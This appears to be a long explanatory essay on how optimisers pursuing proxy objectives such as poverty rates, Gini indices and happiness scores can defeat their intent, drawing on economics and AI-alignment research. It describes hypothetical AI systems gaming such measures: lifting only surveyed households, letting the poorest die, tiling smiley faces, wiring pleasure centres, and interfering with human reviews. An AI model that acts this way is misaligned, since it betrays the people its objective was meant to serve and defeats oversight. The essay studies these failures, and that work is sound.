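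Sen was writing about India, where the ruling party had campaigned on the slogan "garibi hatao", or "remove poverty". In *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment* (1973), he warned that officials who wanted credit for removing poverty would concentrate on people just below the poverty line. He saw a similar approach in rural schemes that favoured "potentially viable" small farmers, though he didn't show that the choice of poverty measure had caused it.

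His remedy was an index that combines the poverty rate, the average shortfall of the poor and the inequality among them. It gives the most weight to the shortfall of the poorest person, the next most to that of the second poorest, and so on. Even so, the index doesn't protect the poorest in the five-person example. By Sen's formula for small groups, it starts at 0.457. It falls to 0.342 if the two poorest get the 35, as in the table's last row, but to 0.280 if the money lifts the three least poor to the line. Even taking 15 from the poorest to lift the two least poor lowers it, to 0.405.

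The index does this because it still counts each crossing of the line as an improvement. In a footnote to the 1981 book, Sen explained that he had deliberately left crossings out of his argument about transfers, and that having a line brings some arbitrariness of this kind. Bourguignon and Fields showed that the plan that minimises Sen's index may favour the poorest, the least poor or a mixture, depending on the incomes and the budget. The transfer raises the sum of squared shortfalls, however, from 9,425 to 11,925, so an optimiser minimising that sum would not take money from the poorest person.

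A government could also rule out such plans by forbidding the system to take money from anyone. Bourguignon and Fields include this restriction in their model, and note that without it the poverty rate could fall further at the expense of the poorest.

### A learning algorithm that sets transfers

In practice, no government knows everyone's income. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) studied what an optimiser could do with the information real programmes have. They used household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people. Their main poverty line was $2.15 a day in 2017 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living.

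Each survey records how much a household consumes and characteristics an official could check, such as its size, appliances, location and members' schooling. Sahoo and colleagues left out income, because it is hard to verify, and ethnicity, religion and caste, because using them would be politically and ethically contentious. This left between 40 and 420 characteristics, depending on the country.

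An algorithm then learned a rule that uses a household's characteristics to set a payment of zero or more. It trained on 60 per cent of the households to find the rule that would most reduce a chosen measure of poverty within a given budget. Sahoo and colleagues applied the rule to the other 40 per cent, whose consumption data had not been used in training, added the payments to what those households consumed, and counted who was still poor. They fixed most of the procedure in advance so that they couldn't keep adjusting it until the results looked good. Nobody received any money, so the costs are estimates from real survey data, and they leave out any effect of the payments on prices or wages.

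Cutting the poverty rate from 13 per cent overall to 1 per cent in each of the 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year with a rule trained to minimise the poverty gap. The table compares this with other ways of reaching 1 per cent, and with a universal basic income, which pays everybody the full $2.15 and leaves nobody below the line. Some of the costs are approximate because they are calculated from ratios that Sahoo and colleagues report.

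| Policy | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Ideal payments, if everyone's consumption were known | $52 billion |
| Learned payments of any size | $211 billion |
| Learned payments of a single size in each country | $293 billion |
| Learned payments based only on location | $306 billion |
| The same payment to everyone in a country | $370 billion |
| Universal basic income of $2.15 a day | $1.1 trillion |

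Not knowing who is poor makes the programme four times as expensive, because much of the money goes to households that look poor but aren't. Even so, targeting costs 19 per cent as much as the basic income. Sahoo and colleagues extrapolate to the rest of the world and estimate that cutting the global poverty rate to 1 per cent would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of world GDP. The world spends about eight times as much on alcoholic drinks. An earlier version of the study, with 23 countries, gave a similar share of GDP.

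These figures are for a poverty rate of 1 per cent, but the programme's stated objective was zero. Some poor households have a good roof and a refrigerator and look no different from their better-off neighbours, so a rule that reaches every poor household has to pay nearly everyone. Sahoo and colleagues say that literally ending extreme poverty would effectively take a universal basic income. In their sample, eliminating the last percentage point would cost around $900 billion a year, more than four times as much as getting to 1 per cent.

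A minister who announces that the government will end poverty might well accept a rate of 1 per cent and spend the $900 billion on hospitals, but a system told to reach zero at any cost would not. It isn't obvious that the minister would be right to stop there, since 1 per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people.

### Which objectives favour the poorest

Sahoo and colleagues also prove two theorems about which objectives lead to payments that favour the poor. They call a policy weakly equitable if, whenever the budget grows, a worse-off group gets at least as much of the extra money per household as a better-off one. A group means households with the same observable characteristics. One group is worse off than another if, after the payments made so far, the share of its households below each level of consumption is at least as large as the other group's.

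Whether an objective leads to such policies depends on its loss function, which gives each household a penalty that shrinks as its consumption rises. A loss function is convex if each extra dollar reduces the penalty by no more than the dollar before it. The poverty gap is convex, since every dollar below the line reduces the penalty by the same amount and dollars above it don't reduce it at all. The squared gap is also convex. The poverty rate is not, because most dollars given to a very poor household leave its penalty unchanged, and the dollar that lifts the household over the line removes the whole penalty.

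Theorem 1 states that for any non-convex loss function, under some technical conditions, there is a population in which the best policy isn't weakly equitable. Minimising the poverty rate can therefore short-change the poorest, but it won't necessarily do so in every country. Theorem 2 states that for any convex loss function, including every member of the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke family with α of 1 or more, the best policy is weakly equitable in every population. Both theorems assume that a household's characteristics never reveal its exact consumption.

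This last assumption makes the poverty gap a more useful target. When the government knew all incomes, a cent reduced the gap equally whether it went to the poorest or the least poor. Now suppose the government can see only which village a household lives in. In one village, 80 per cent of households are poor, most of them far below the line. In another, 40 per cent are poor, most of them only a few cents short. A cent given to a random household reduces the gap only if that household is poor, so on average it reduces the gap twice as much in the first village. To minimise the gap, the government would send money there until the two villages had the same share of poor households. To minimise the rate, it would send the first payments to the second village, where a few cents each would lift many people over the line.

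Sahoo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Minimising the gap also makes the poverty rate in the worst-affected group as low as the budget allows.

### Training on the rate and training on the gap

Sahoo and colleagues tried training the algorithm on the headline rate, as a government that cares only about the rate might want to. The resulting policies cost at least as much for a given cut in the rate as the policies trained on the gap. In the full sample, with payments of any size, training on the gap was somewhat cheaper.

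Minimising the rate is statistically harder because the algorithm has to estimate how many households of each type sit at each distance below the line, which takes a lot of data. Minimising the gap requires only quantiles, such as the level of consumption that 90 per cent of similar households exceed, and standard neural networks estimate these well. The rate-trained algorithm also had to use fewer household characteristics, but this wasn't the main problem, because training on the gap with the same reduced set worked almost as well as with the full set.

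The result is encouraging for anyone choosing an objective today, but it may not hold as data and algorithms improve. With perfect information, no policy could achieve a lower poverty rate than the one that minimises it. Better data and algorithms should therefore make training on the rate more attractive to a government that wants to announce a lower rate. They would also remove some of the protection that the algorithm's limited information now gives the poorest, and bring the programme closer to the five-person example, where an optimiser that had data on every income left the two poorest with nothing.

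Minimising the gap has an obvious omission of its own, since it places no value on helping people just above the line. To see how much this matters, Sahoo and colleagues trained another set of policies to maximise the average logarithm of consumption. On this scale, doubling a household's consumption counts the same whether it starts at $1 or $10 a day, so a dollar is worth more to the poor but is never worthless. With the same budgets, the policies trained on the gap raised average log consumption by only 1 per cent less. (Elsewhere in the paper, the 1 per cent refers to the level reached, which would make the loss a larger share of the gain.)

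The two objectives didn't diverge because the surveys don't allow the algorithm to distinguish households just above the poverty line from those just below it, and the households most likely to be poor are also the ones likely to benefit most from a dollar. With finer distinctions, the objectives could have diverged, since a dollar given to a household just above the line raises log consumption nearly as much as a dollar given to one just below, but doesn't reduce the poverty gap.

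This is a counterexample to the idea that a useful objective must spell out everything people value. The poverty gap can be defined in one line and leaves out courts, health and family life, yet optimising it hard gives results close to those from optimising a much broader measure of welfare. This works partly because the algorithm can only hand out money, so it cannot carry out drastic plans such as seizing all wealth.

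### What the number misses

A system that minimises measured poverty has no reason to help people whom the surveys miss. The surveys behind these estimates under-represent refugees, displaced people and stateless people, especially those in camps. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that giving every refugee and internally displaced person the full $2.15 a day would raise the global cost only from 0.28 to at most 0.32 per cent of world GDP.

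The surveys also treat everyone in a household as consuming the same amount. So a girl who eats last in a family just above the poverty line counts as not poor, however little food is left for her.

The poverty line itself can also change. In June 2025, the World Bank replaced the $2.15 line with one of $3.00 in 2021 prices. The Bank takes the median of the national poverty lines of low-income countries, 23 of them this time. The median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. Together with new price and survey data, the change raised the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million.

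Raising the line to $3.00 a day made nobody poorer. According to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), inflation alone would have moved the line only to $2.38, and the new data showed that the world's poorest were somewhat better off than previously thought. At $2.38, about 540 million people would have counted as extremely poor in 2024, compared with 817 million at $3.00. Most of the increase in the line came from low-income countries that had raised their own national lines, often after adopting better surveys.

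Moving the poverty line changes an optimiser's task. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that cutting the poverty rate to 1 per cent at the $3.00 line would cost $347 billion a year in their 34 countries, 64 per cent more than at the old line. A system trained on the old line would have treated the people between the two lines as needing no further help.

Moving the poverty line can raise or lower the poverty rate without changing how much money anyone has, and so can changing the survey questions. In India's older surveys, households reported what they had consumed in the past 30 days. In the newer ones, they report perishable goods for the past 7 days and some rarely bought items for the past year, and recorded consumption is higher. New data from India helped reduce the estimated number of extremely poor people in South Asia by 45 million, even though the line had gone up. The World Bank regards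 the new surveys as an improvement, and it is probably right, but a system rewarded for a low poverty rate would favour whichever questionnaire gave the lowest figure.

Households can respond to the measure too. *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (Levitt, 2026), an article on the earlier version of the study, describes two families with the same income, one with a thatched roof and one with a tin roof. The family with the thatched roof would get more money. That could discourage people from replacing their thatch, although Sahoo and colleagues cite research from Indonesia that found little sign of eligibility rules distorting what people bought. Basing payments only on location would weaken this incentive but cost 45 per cent more.

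A government can also lower the poverty rate by accident. In another example from *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, raising the price of rice lifts some farmers from just below the poverty line to above it, but makes the poorest people, who have to buy their rice, poorer. The rate falls because the farmers are no longer counted as poor and the poorest already were.

A more capable system might ignore the wider economy and raise the incomes of only the people surveyed. Household surveys typically cover between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of a country's population, which in a country of 50 million is at most 5,000 people. Paying each of them $2.15 a day would cost less than $4 million a year and would bring the measured poverty rate to zero. This is a thought experiment, and a fairly simple remedy is to keep the system from finding out who is in the sample.

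Deaths are harder to deal with, because all these measures are averages over the living. In the five-person example, after the government lifts the three least poor to the line, two people are still poor. If the poorer of them then starves to death, the poverty rate falls from 40 to 25 per cent, the average shortfall from 26 to 12.5, and the average squared shortfall from 1,780 to 625. Choosing a better value of α wouldn't help. The government would have to keep the dead in the calculation, for example by counting anyone who died during the programme as a person with no income.

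## A plan to make incomes equal

To reduce inequality, as with poverty, a government first has to measure it. Economists usually use the Gini index, which compares the gaps between people's incomes with their total income. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything.

Suppose three people have incomes of 20, 40 and 90, and the government tells a powerful AI system to bring the inequality index to zero. Giving each person 50 would achieve this, but so would leaving each with 10, because the index depends only on how incomes compare with one another. The system's objective gives it no reason to prefer the first plan. The second may even be easier, since stopping a rich person from earning takes less skill than making a poor person productive.

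Some people go further and claim that such a system would destabilise society. They argue that its objective counts incomes but gives no weight to public trust, investment or whether anyone agreed to the plan. If the system can narrow a gap by seizing a factory overnight, it will, even though other owners will then stop building factories. That loss doesn't lower its score, so it carries on until incomes are equal but hardly anyone is willing to invest or pay taxes.

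A system with a long horizon might stop well short of this. If it has to keep everyone on a decent income for 20 years, it needs honest tax returns and working factories, so it has a reason to protect trust and investment. A system that only minimises the Gini index lacks that reason, because the index is also perfect when everyone is equally poor, and keeping people poor needs no tax revenue. Much depends, then, on whether the objective also counts how much people have.

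### When valued things compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out when an incomplete objective does this kind of damage. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them.

The model makes four main assumptions. People are better off whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses up more of them. Each attribute has a minimum. Finally, the machine changes the world gradually and keeps going until the stated score is as high as possible, or forever if the score has no maximum.

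Their first theorem is that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute the objective left out will be at its minimum. As long as any trust or investment remains, the machine can give some up and use the freed resources to increase what it was told to maximise.

That might still be a good trade for people, but their second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each extra unit of an attribute takes more resources to produce, or is worth less, than the one before. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, people can end up below any given level of well-being, and no choice of algorithm prevents it.

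In a made-up example, a country values a point of income equality, investment or public trust equally, so the intended score is their sum. Raising an attribute from 0 to 1 takes one unit of resources, from 1 to 2 takes two more, from 2 to 3 takes three more, and so on. Attributes can also be negative, and each point below zero frees one unit. Negative investment means that machines wear out faster than anyone replaces them, and negative trust means that people expect the state to cheat them. The country has 45 units to use, and the stated objective is equality alone.

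| Equality (the stated score) | Investment | Public trust | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 20 | −82 | −83 | −145 |

At first the programme succeeds. Equality is low and easy to raise, so the country gains more than it gives up. Anyone who judged the system by its early results would want to keep it running. After the second row, each further point of equality does more harm than good, and the intended score falls without limit while the stated score keeps rising.

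Real incomes can't become more equal once they are identical, so an actual system would stop before reaching the bottom of the table. The model also assumes that trust always uses up resources, but in practice it can save them. For example, a tax office needs fewer inspectors when people pay willingly. If equality and trust support each other, an optimiser that raises one may raise the other, at least for a while.

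### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if people can replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the machine off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a machine that doesn't avoid waste could destroy a huge amount of trust for a tiny gain in equality. The only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately.

They get a better result by assuming that the machine is efficient, giving up an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources. People can then make steady gains by naming whichever attributes currently benefit them most per unit of resources. In the table's first row, another point of equality takes three units, while another point of investment or trust takes seven, so the government should name equality. In the second row all three take six, and the government should switch the machine off. If it leaves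 the machine running until the third row, it should name trust, which then takes only three.

This works only if the machine is slow compared with the people supervising it. If equality rises by one point a year, people who review it annually will catch the peak after three years. If it rises by eight points a year, they will find equality at 10 and the intended score at zero at their first review. People must also still be able to change the objective, so the guarantee fails if the system interferes with a review.

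Another method is to forbid the machine from changing anything the objective doesn't mention. Any gain in the stated score is then a real gain, but there may be none. In the table's first row the country is using all its resources, so equality can't increase while investment and trust are frozen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome. At each step people name the attributes with the most and least benefit per unit of resources, and the machine trades between those while holding the rest fixed. Updating also means people don't have to specify everything in advance. That requirement makes the safe objectives in the bound of Marklund and colleagues so long. But somebody still has to notice that trust is falling, and surveys of trust take months.

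*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that naming every attribute at the start can fail too, because the objective may still get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose the government names equality, investment and trust, but gives a point of equality ten times the weight of a point of investment or trust. The table's second row, the best for the country, now scores 60. The fourth and fifth rows both score 90, so the system will choose one of those.

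Cross and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind can lead to a very bad outcome if and only if some efficient outcome is very bad. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They show that harmful weightings exist, but not how often a government or a training process would pick one. A weight of ten is a large error, and voters might well notice it.

### Simulated tax planners

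*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at Salesforce and Harvard, describes a simulated economy in which a planner sets taxes and workers respond. In the first version, four workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, so some earn much more per house. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn by trial and error to get the most from their money and effort, and the planner learns the same way to raise its own objective.

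That objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, rescaled so that equality runs from 0 to 1, and productivity is the total amount of money. For the three people with 20, 40 and 90, equality is 0.533 and the total is 150, which gives a score of 80. Giving each of them 50 raises the score to 150, while leaving each with 10 lowers it to 30, so the objective does not favor making everyone equally poor.

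Its omissions are less obvious. If you rank N people from poorest to richest and write xₖ for the money of person k, the product works out as

equality × productivity = 2 × Σ xₖ (N − k)/(N − 1).

With three people, this is twice the poorest person's money plus the middle person's, or 2 × 20 + 40 = 80. The richest person's money has zero weight, however many people there are, so the planner gains nothing when that person gets another coin, unless it can tax the coin. The formula also leaves out effort, so a plan that made everyone work twice as long for slightly more money would count as an improvement.

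Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the tax rate at each income as

rate = (1 − G)/(1 − G + αe).

Here G is the weight society puts on people above that income, α describes how incomes above it are spread, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly people cut their earnings when taxes rise. The planner's score was 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula's. Compared with no taxes, equality rose by 47 per cent and productivity fell by 11 per cent.

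The simulations also included total redistribution, which gives every worker the same income. It produced perfect equality and very low productivity. This is the closest these simulations come to a system that optimizes only for equality, and the collapse in output supports part of the claim. The planner avoided that collapse because its objective also counted output.

A second version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), added another objective, an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those who earn less. Utility rises with money and falls with work, so this objective does count effort. With four workers, the planner beat the Saez formula by 8 per cent on this objective and by 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

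In the second version, the planner also raised the rate on the second-highest bracket, and the most skilled builder responded by buying less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who earned far too little to pay that rate themselves. The Saez formula misses this side effect because it assumes that workers respond to taxes independently. A standard estimate from the simulated data put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula performed best with a value of about 3. If G is 0.4 and α is 1.5, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the formula's tax rate from 31 to 12 per cent.

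Skilled workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. The planner still did better than the alternatives, but the workers could only move, gather, trade and build. They couldn't emigrate, vote or refuse to pay. A simulation like this can show people working less, but not a loss of trust. Zheng and colleagues warn that their results aren't ready for real-world policy.

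Later simulations have used other planners. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set the taxes and achieved more equality than the Saez formula without much loss of productivity. In *ADAGE* (2025), the planner raised social welfare by getting households to work less. A fall in output isn't always harmful, since people also value their free time.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to play the planner and up to 100 workers, each with a short biography. In one setting, workers lost utility if they judged that the tax system treated them badly, so the planner's score included something a little like consent. Welfare there was 93 per cent higher than under US federal tax rates. However, the judgements came from a small language model playing characters such as a teacher or an entrepreneur, so the result is weak evidence about real taxpayers.

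Their result on speed is more useful. Welfare reached 62 per cent of the best achievable level when the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, and 90 per cent when it changed them every 128. The planner made roughly 40 changes in either case, so the difference probably comes from how long the workers had to adjust. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a similar limit on speed, but there the people supervising the machine need the time.

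### A redistribution rule trained on votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment in which real people voted, which the simulated workers in the AI Economist can't do. The participants played an investment game for real money in groups of four. In each round, players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and then shared it out under some rule. One player always received 10 coins a round, and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group.

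The simplest rule divides the fund equally among the four players, regardless of who paid in. Each coin contributed becomes 1.6 coins, so the player who contributed it gets back only 0.4. Contributions fell as the game went on. Equal shares measurably reduced investment here, although the game lasted minutes and involved small sums.

Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to find a rule that players would vote for. The system practised on neural networks that imitated earlier players. New groups of people then tried its rule and a rival before voting. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal division and 61 per cent against a rule that returned to each player 1.6 times what they had put in. Its closest rival paid players according to the share of their own coins they contributed. The AI's rule beat it by 54.5 per cent to 45.5 overall, but had no clear lead when starting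 coins were most unequal. The AI's rule also won by 63 to 37 against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote.

The winning rule rewarded people for giving a large share of what they had, which favoured those who started with less. It returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

The researchers also trained a rule in a simulation where players cared only about their own earnings. When starting coins were unequal, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players and gave little to the richest. When real people played under it, the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. Although the rule favoured three of the four players, 57 per cent of players preferred the other rule. For a system designed to win votes, the richest player's cooperation had no value in itself, but the other players' earnings depended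 on it.

An objective based on votes requires only enough consent to win, and a majority has less reason to protect people it doesn't depend on. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. Such a tyranny arose in one of Karten and colleagues' simulations, in which three workers elected one of themselves to set taxes. Two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility.

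### Objections to a tax system that works

*Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which a country broadly agrees to reduce inequality and uses an AI system to do it. The government chooses a measure of equality, decides which taxes and exemptions the system may change, and gives it detailed data on incomes, wealth and behaviour. The system then tries different policies on the actual population, tracks what people do and keeps adjusting. The scenario doesn't involve a malfunction of the system or a collapse of society.

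They add that the goal would need a safeguard against levelling everyone down, such as a rule that puts the worst-off first. Even with that safeguard, they still have three objections. First, pursuing one goal this hard crowds out others, particularly individual freedom. Second, the system treats taxpayers as a means to an end, and so overrides their own sense of what they owe one another. Third, the system learns how to shape what citizens want, which undermines the idea that people choose their own ends.

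The objection about freedom is the familiar problem of an omitted attribute, and a government could partly address it by limiting what the system may do. The objection about treating people as means is weaker than it looks, because a tax office also takes money from people who would rather keep it. The objection about shaping preferences is the most serious, because if the system can raise its score by changing what voters want, winning a vote no longer shows that its policy is good for them.

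Mökander and Schroeder also see a benefit in having to write down the goal before a machine can optimise it, because the public can then argue about it. Few people understand tax law, but most can discuss how equal they want their country to be. They add that officials' discretion and uneven enforcement have softened the effects of existing laws, so applying a law perfectly could show people that they never much liked it.

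Writing the goal down helps only if people can see what it implies. "Equality times productivity" gives no weight to the richest person's money, but the phrase sounds fair, and it takes some algebra to find this out. A government that adopted such a goal ought to publish worked examples along with the formula.

### What happens when money and land change hands

Some of the best evidence on large transfers comes from a field experiment in rural Kenya, reported in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages, choosing at random which villages got more. The payments totalled over 15 per cent of the local economy's annual output. Recipients consumed and owned more. Households and businesses that got nothing also gained, prices hardly rose,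 and each dollar given increased local output by an estimated $2.50.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a large, sudden transfer is destabilising in itself. However, the money in Kenya came from outside the villages. Nobody there lost income or property to pay for it, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when the state takes from some to give to others.

Deon Filmer and colleagues found that a cash programme in the Philippines had a harmful side effect. Where most households qualified for payments, the prices of perishable, protein-rich foods such as eggs and fresh fish rose. Children in the qualifying households were better nourished, but stunting became more common among young children in the households that didn't qualify. A system that counted only the recipients' results would have missed this. This harm is serious but far short of social collapse, and a government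 could reduce it by paying everyone in such places or by helping more food reach the markets.

Land reform is a better test of taking property, because owners lose something they can fight over. In a large, coercive reform that began in 1969, Peru's military government broke up big estates and gave most of the land to the people who worked on it. In *Land Reform and Civil Conflict* (2020), Michael Albertus compared neighbouring districts and found that those with more reform had less violence during the civil war that began in 1980. The reform seems to have made later conflict less likely where it went furthest.

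Soviet collectivisation is a case on the other side. From 1929 the government forced most peasants onto collective farms within a few years. Many killed their animals to avoid giving them up, and millions of people died in the famine of 1932–33. The state was also taking grain to feed cities and pay for industry, so equality was at most a small part of its aim. Still, the outcome roughly fits the destabilisation claim, since the government seized property quickly, ignored the effect on production and left nobody able to stop it.

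The general claim that redistribution destabilises societies is therefore too strong. A one-off, donor-funded transfer worth 15 per cent of a local economy did not do so in Kenya, and in Peru violence fell even after a large seizure of land. The claim is much more plausible for a plan to take nearly everything above the average within a few months, faster than people can adjust or object. Nobody has tested such a plan with an AI system outside a simulation, and a government could prevent it by capping how much the system may take in a year.

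## An order to make people happy

A system told to make people happy can change the people and leave their circumstances alone, whereas one told to end poverty or equalise incomes has to change what people own or earn. Writers on AI have argued about versions of the order to make people happy since 2001. All are thought experiments, though the first began as a serious design.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

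*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a magazine column about keeping very capable machines safe, proposed the design. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he worried that a "super-intelligent lawyer" would look for loopholes in them. He wanted machines that loved people instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build the recogniser into a more capable machine as the fixed source of its rewards, and that machine would learn whatever behaviour made people happy.

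Hibbard himself noticed that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. If three people rate their happiness at 9, 8 and 2 out of 10, the average is 6.3, and it rises to 8.5 when the third one dies. In 2006 he suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy, the same correction that the poverty measures needed. In this example, it would lower the average to 5.7.

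Yudkowsky saw a different problem. In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, he asked whether the recogniser would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence that took its rewards from the recogniser might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The recogniser would then detect more smiles than ever before, even though no people would be left to be happy.

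Hibbard was annoyed, and replied in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a person and wouldn't be fooled by a smiley face. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because it requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a human being.

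In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from deciding which of them counts as a smile. A superintelligence could easily see that a molecular smiley face differs from a human one. But its training examples might include only people, cats, boats and cars, which would fit a rule that counts the molecular smiley face as a smile just as well as a rule that doesn't. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

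The number of rules that fit the labelled examples is enormous. A black-and-white picture two pixels wide and two pixels high can take 16 forms, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels ten of the forms, there are still 64 ways to sort the other six. At 256 pixels on each side, there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 to the power of that number.

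Hibbard had a decent reply to this. People face the same enormous choice of rules, yet they agree about nearly everything they classify. In another email from June 2006, he argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. Almost everyone would say a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He had already revised his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reward, instead of relying on a recogniser fixed in advance.

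Later results in machine learning supported both men. Image classifiers became very accurate on ordinary photographs, as Hibbard expected. But in 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a leading classifier would score as highly as possible. Some of the images they found looked to people like static or wavy lines, but the classifier labelled them as familiar animals and objects with over 99 per cent confidence. High accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore gives little assurance about the images an optimiser will find when it searches for the highest score. They searched against a fixed classifier, so their result is stronger evidence against Hibbard's 2001 design than against the 2004 one, which would let people correct the machine as it ran.

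Yudkowsky thought that the 2004 version would fail too, because the machine could mass-produce cheap objects that resembled people saying "Yes, that's happiness!" He also argued that a perfect smile detector wouldn't be enough. The machine would seem to work while it was weak and could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful, it could wire a human face into a permanent smile and make copies of it.

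Hibbard eventually gave up the idea for another reason. By 2008 he wanted the machine to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admits that such a machine would modify people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still calls the smiley-face claim an error, though a moot one. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, predicts that Hibbard's machine would build cheap animatronic dolls that mimic happy people. Soares says in a footnote that Hibbard has acknowledged this flaw, but the flaw Hibbard acknowledged was that the machine would modify people.

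I think the flaw he admitted is the more serious.

Better recognition would rule out dolls and drawings, but a machine that recognises satisfaction perfectly can still increase it by lowering what people hope for.

### From smiles to electrodes

In his version in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts with an order to make people smile and words it more precisely as each attempt fails. Danaher's IEET summary goes through the steps.

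| Order | What the system does | How this meets the words | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyses everyone's face in a beaming smile | Every face has the shape of a smile | The pleasure that a smile normally expresses, and the use of their faces |
| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles | The muscles contract on a signal from the brain, and nothing else touches them | The same pleasure, and control over part of their own brains |
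| Make us happy | Puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leaves them on | People feel intense pleasure all the time | Their work, friendships and plans, and any wish to return to them |

In the first two rows, the system produces smiles, which are a proxy for happiness, without producing happiness. The third row fails differently. If happiness is a pleasant feeling, the people with electrodes really are happy. Measuring happiness more accurately would not reveal a fault, because the fault lies in what the order left out.

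Other wordings of the order also have unwanted solutions. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider a machine powerful enough to rearrange matter at will. If told to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it could rewire people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground, which would also end conflicts between people's desires. If told to maximise pleasure, with no mention of people, it could fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one pleasant experience.

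As in Arbital's heroin example, patches don't help much. If a machine is forbidden to use drugs, Soares expects it to stimulate pleasure centres directly instead. He would prefer a system that notices ambiguities in its training examples and asks about them. Even that is hard to get right, because the system might ask whether people care about wind patterns in its first week and altitude in its second, and not ask whether happy-looking figures need brains until long after its programmers had lost interest.

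There is some evidence that electrodes can do roughly what Bostrom's example requires. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that stimulated their own brains. According to Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the rats pressed it without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and neglected food and water until they died. *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969) reports that patients with electrodes deep in their brains looked pleased, said the stimulation felt pleasant, and wanted it again.

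Wanting the stimulation again is weaker evidence of happiness than it seems. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking, and has argued that many of these electrodes may have produced craving more than enjoyment. If he is right, a system that measured happiness by how eagerly people asked for more could leave them desperate and record that as success.

### The argument for the drug

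The drug version needs less exotic technology, and it makes a short argument:

1. The order names a feeling.
2. A drug produces that feeling more cheaply than social reform does.
3. An optimiser chooses the cheapest way to produce what the order names.
4. So the optimiser chooses the drug.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each of them is open to question.

The first premise depends on what "happy" means. People who call themselves happy may mean that they are in a good mood or that their lives are going well. Someone has to pick a meaning before a conventional program can use the word. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a definition has to end in mathematical operations and the contents of memory. A language model can take the word as people ordinarily use it, and would probably count a family's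 damp flat as relevant. But a developer who wants to train a system needs a score, and the easy scores are answers to questions such as "how happy do you feel today?" So the premise is false if "happy" has its ordinary meaning, but quite likely true if it means a high score.

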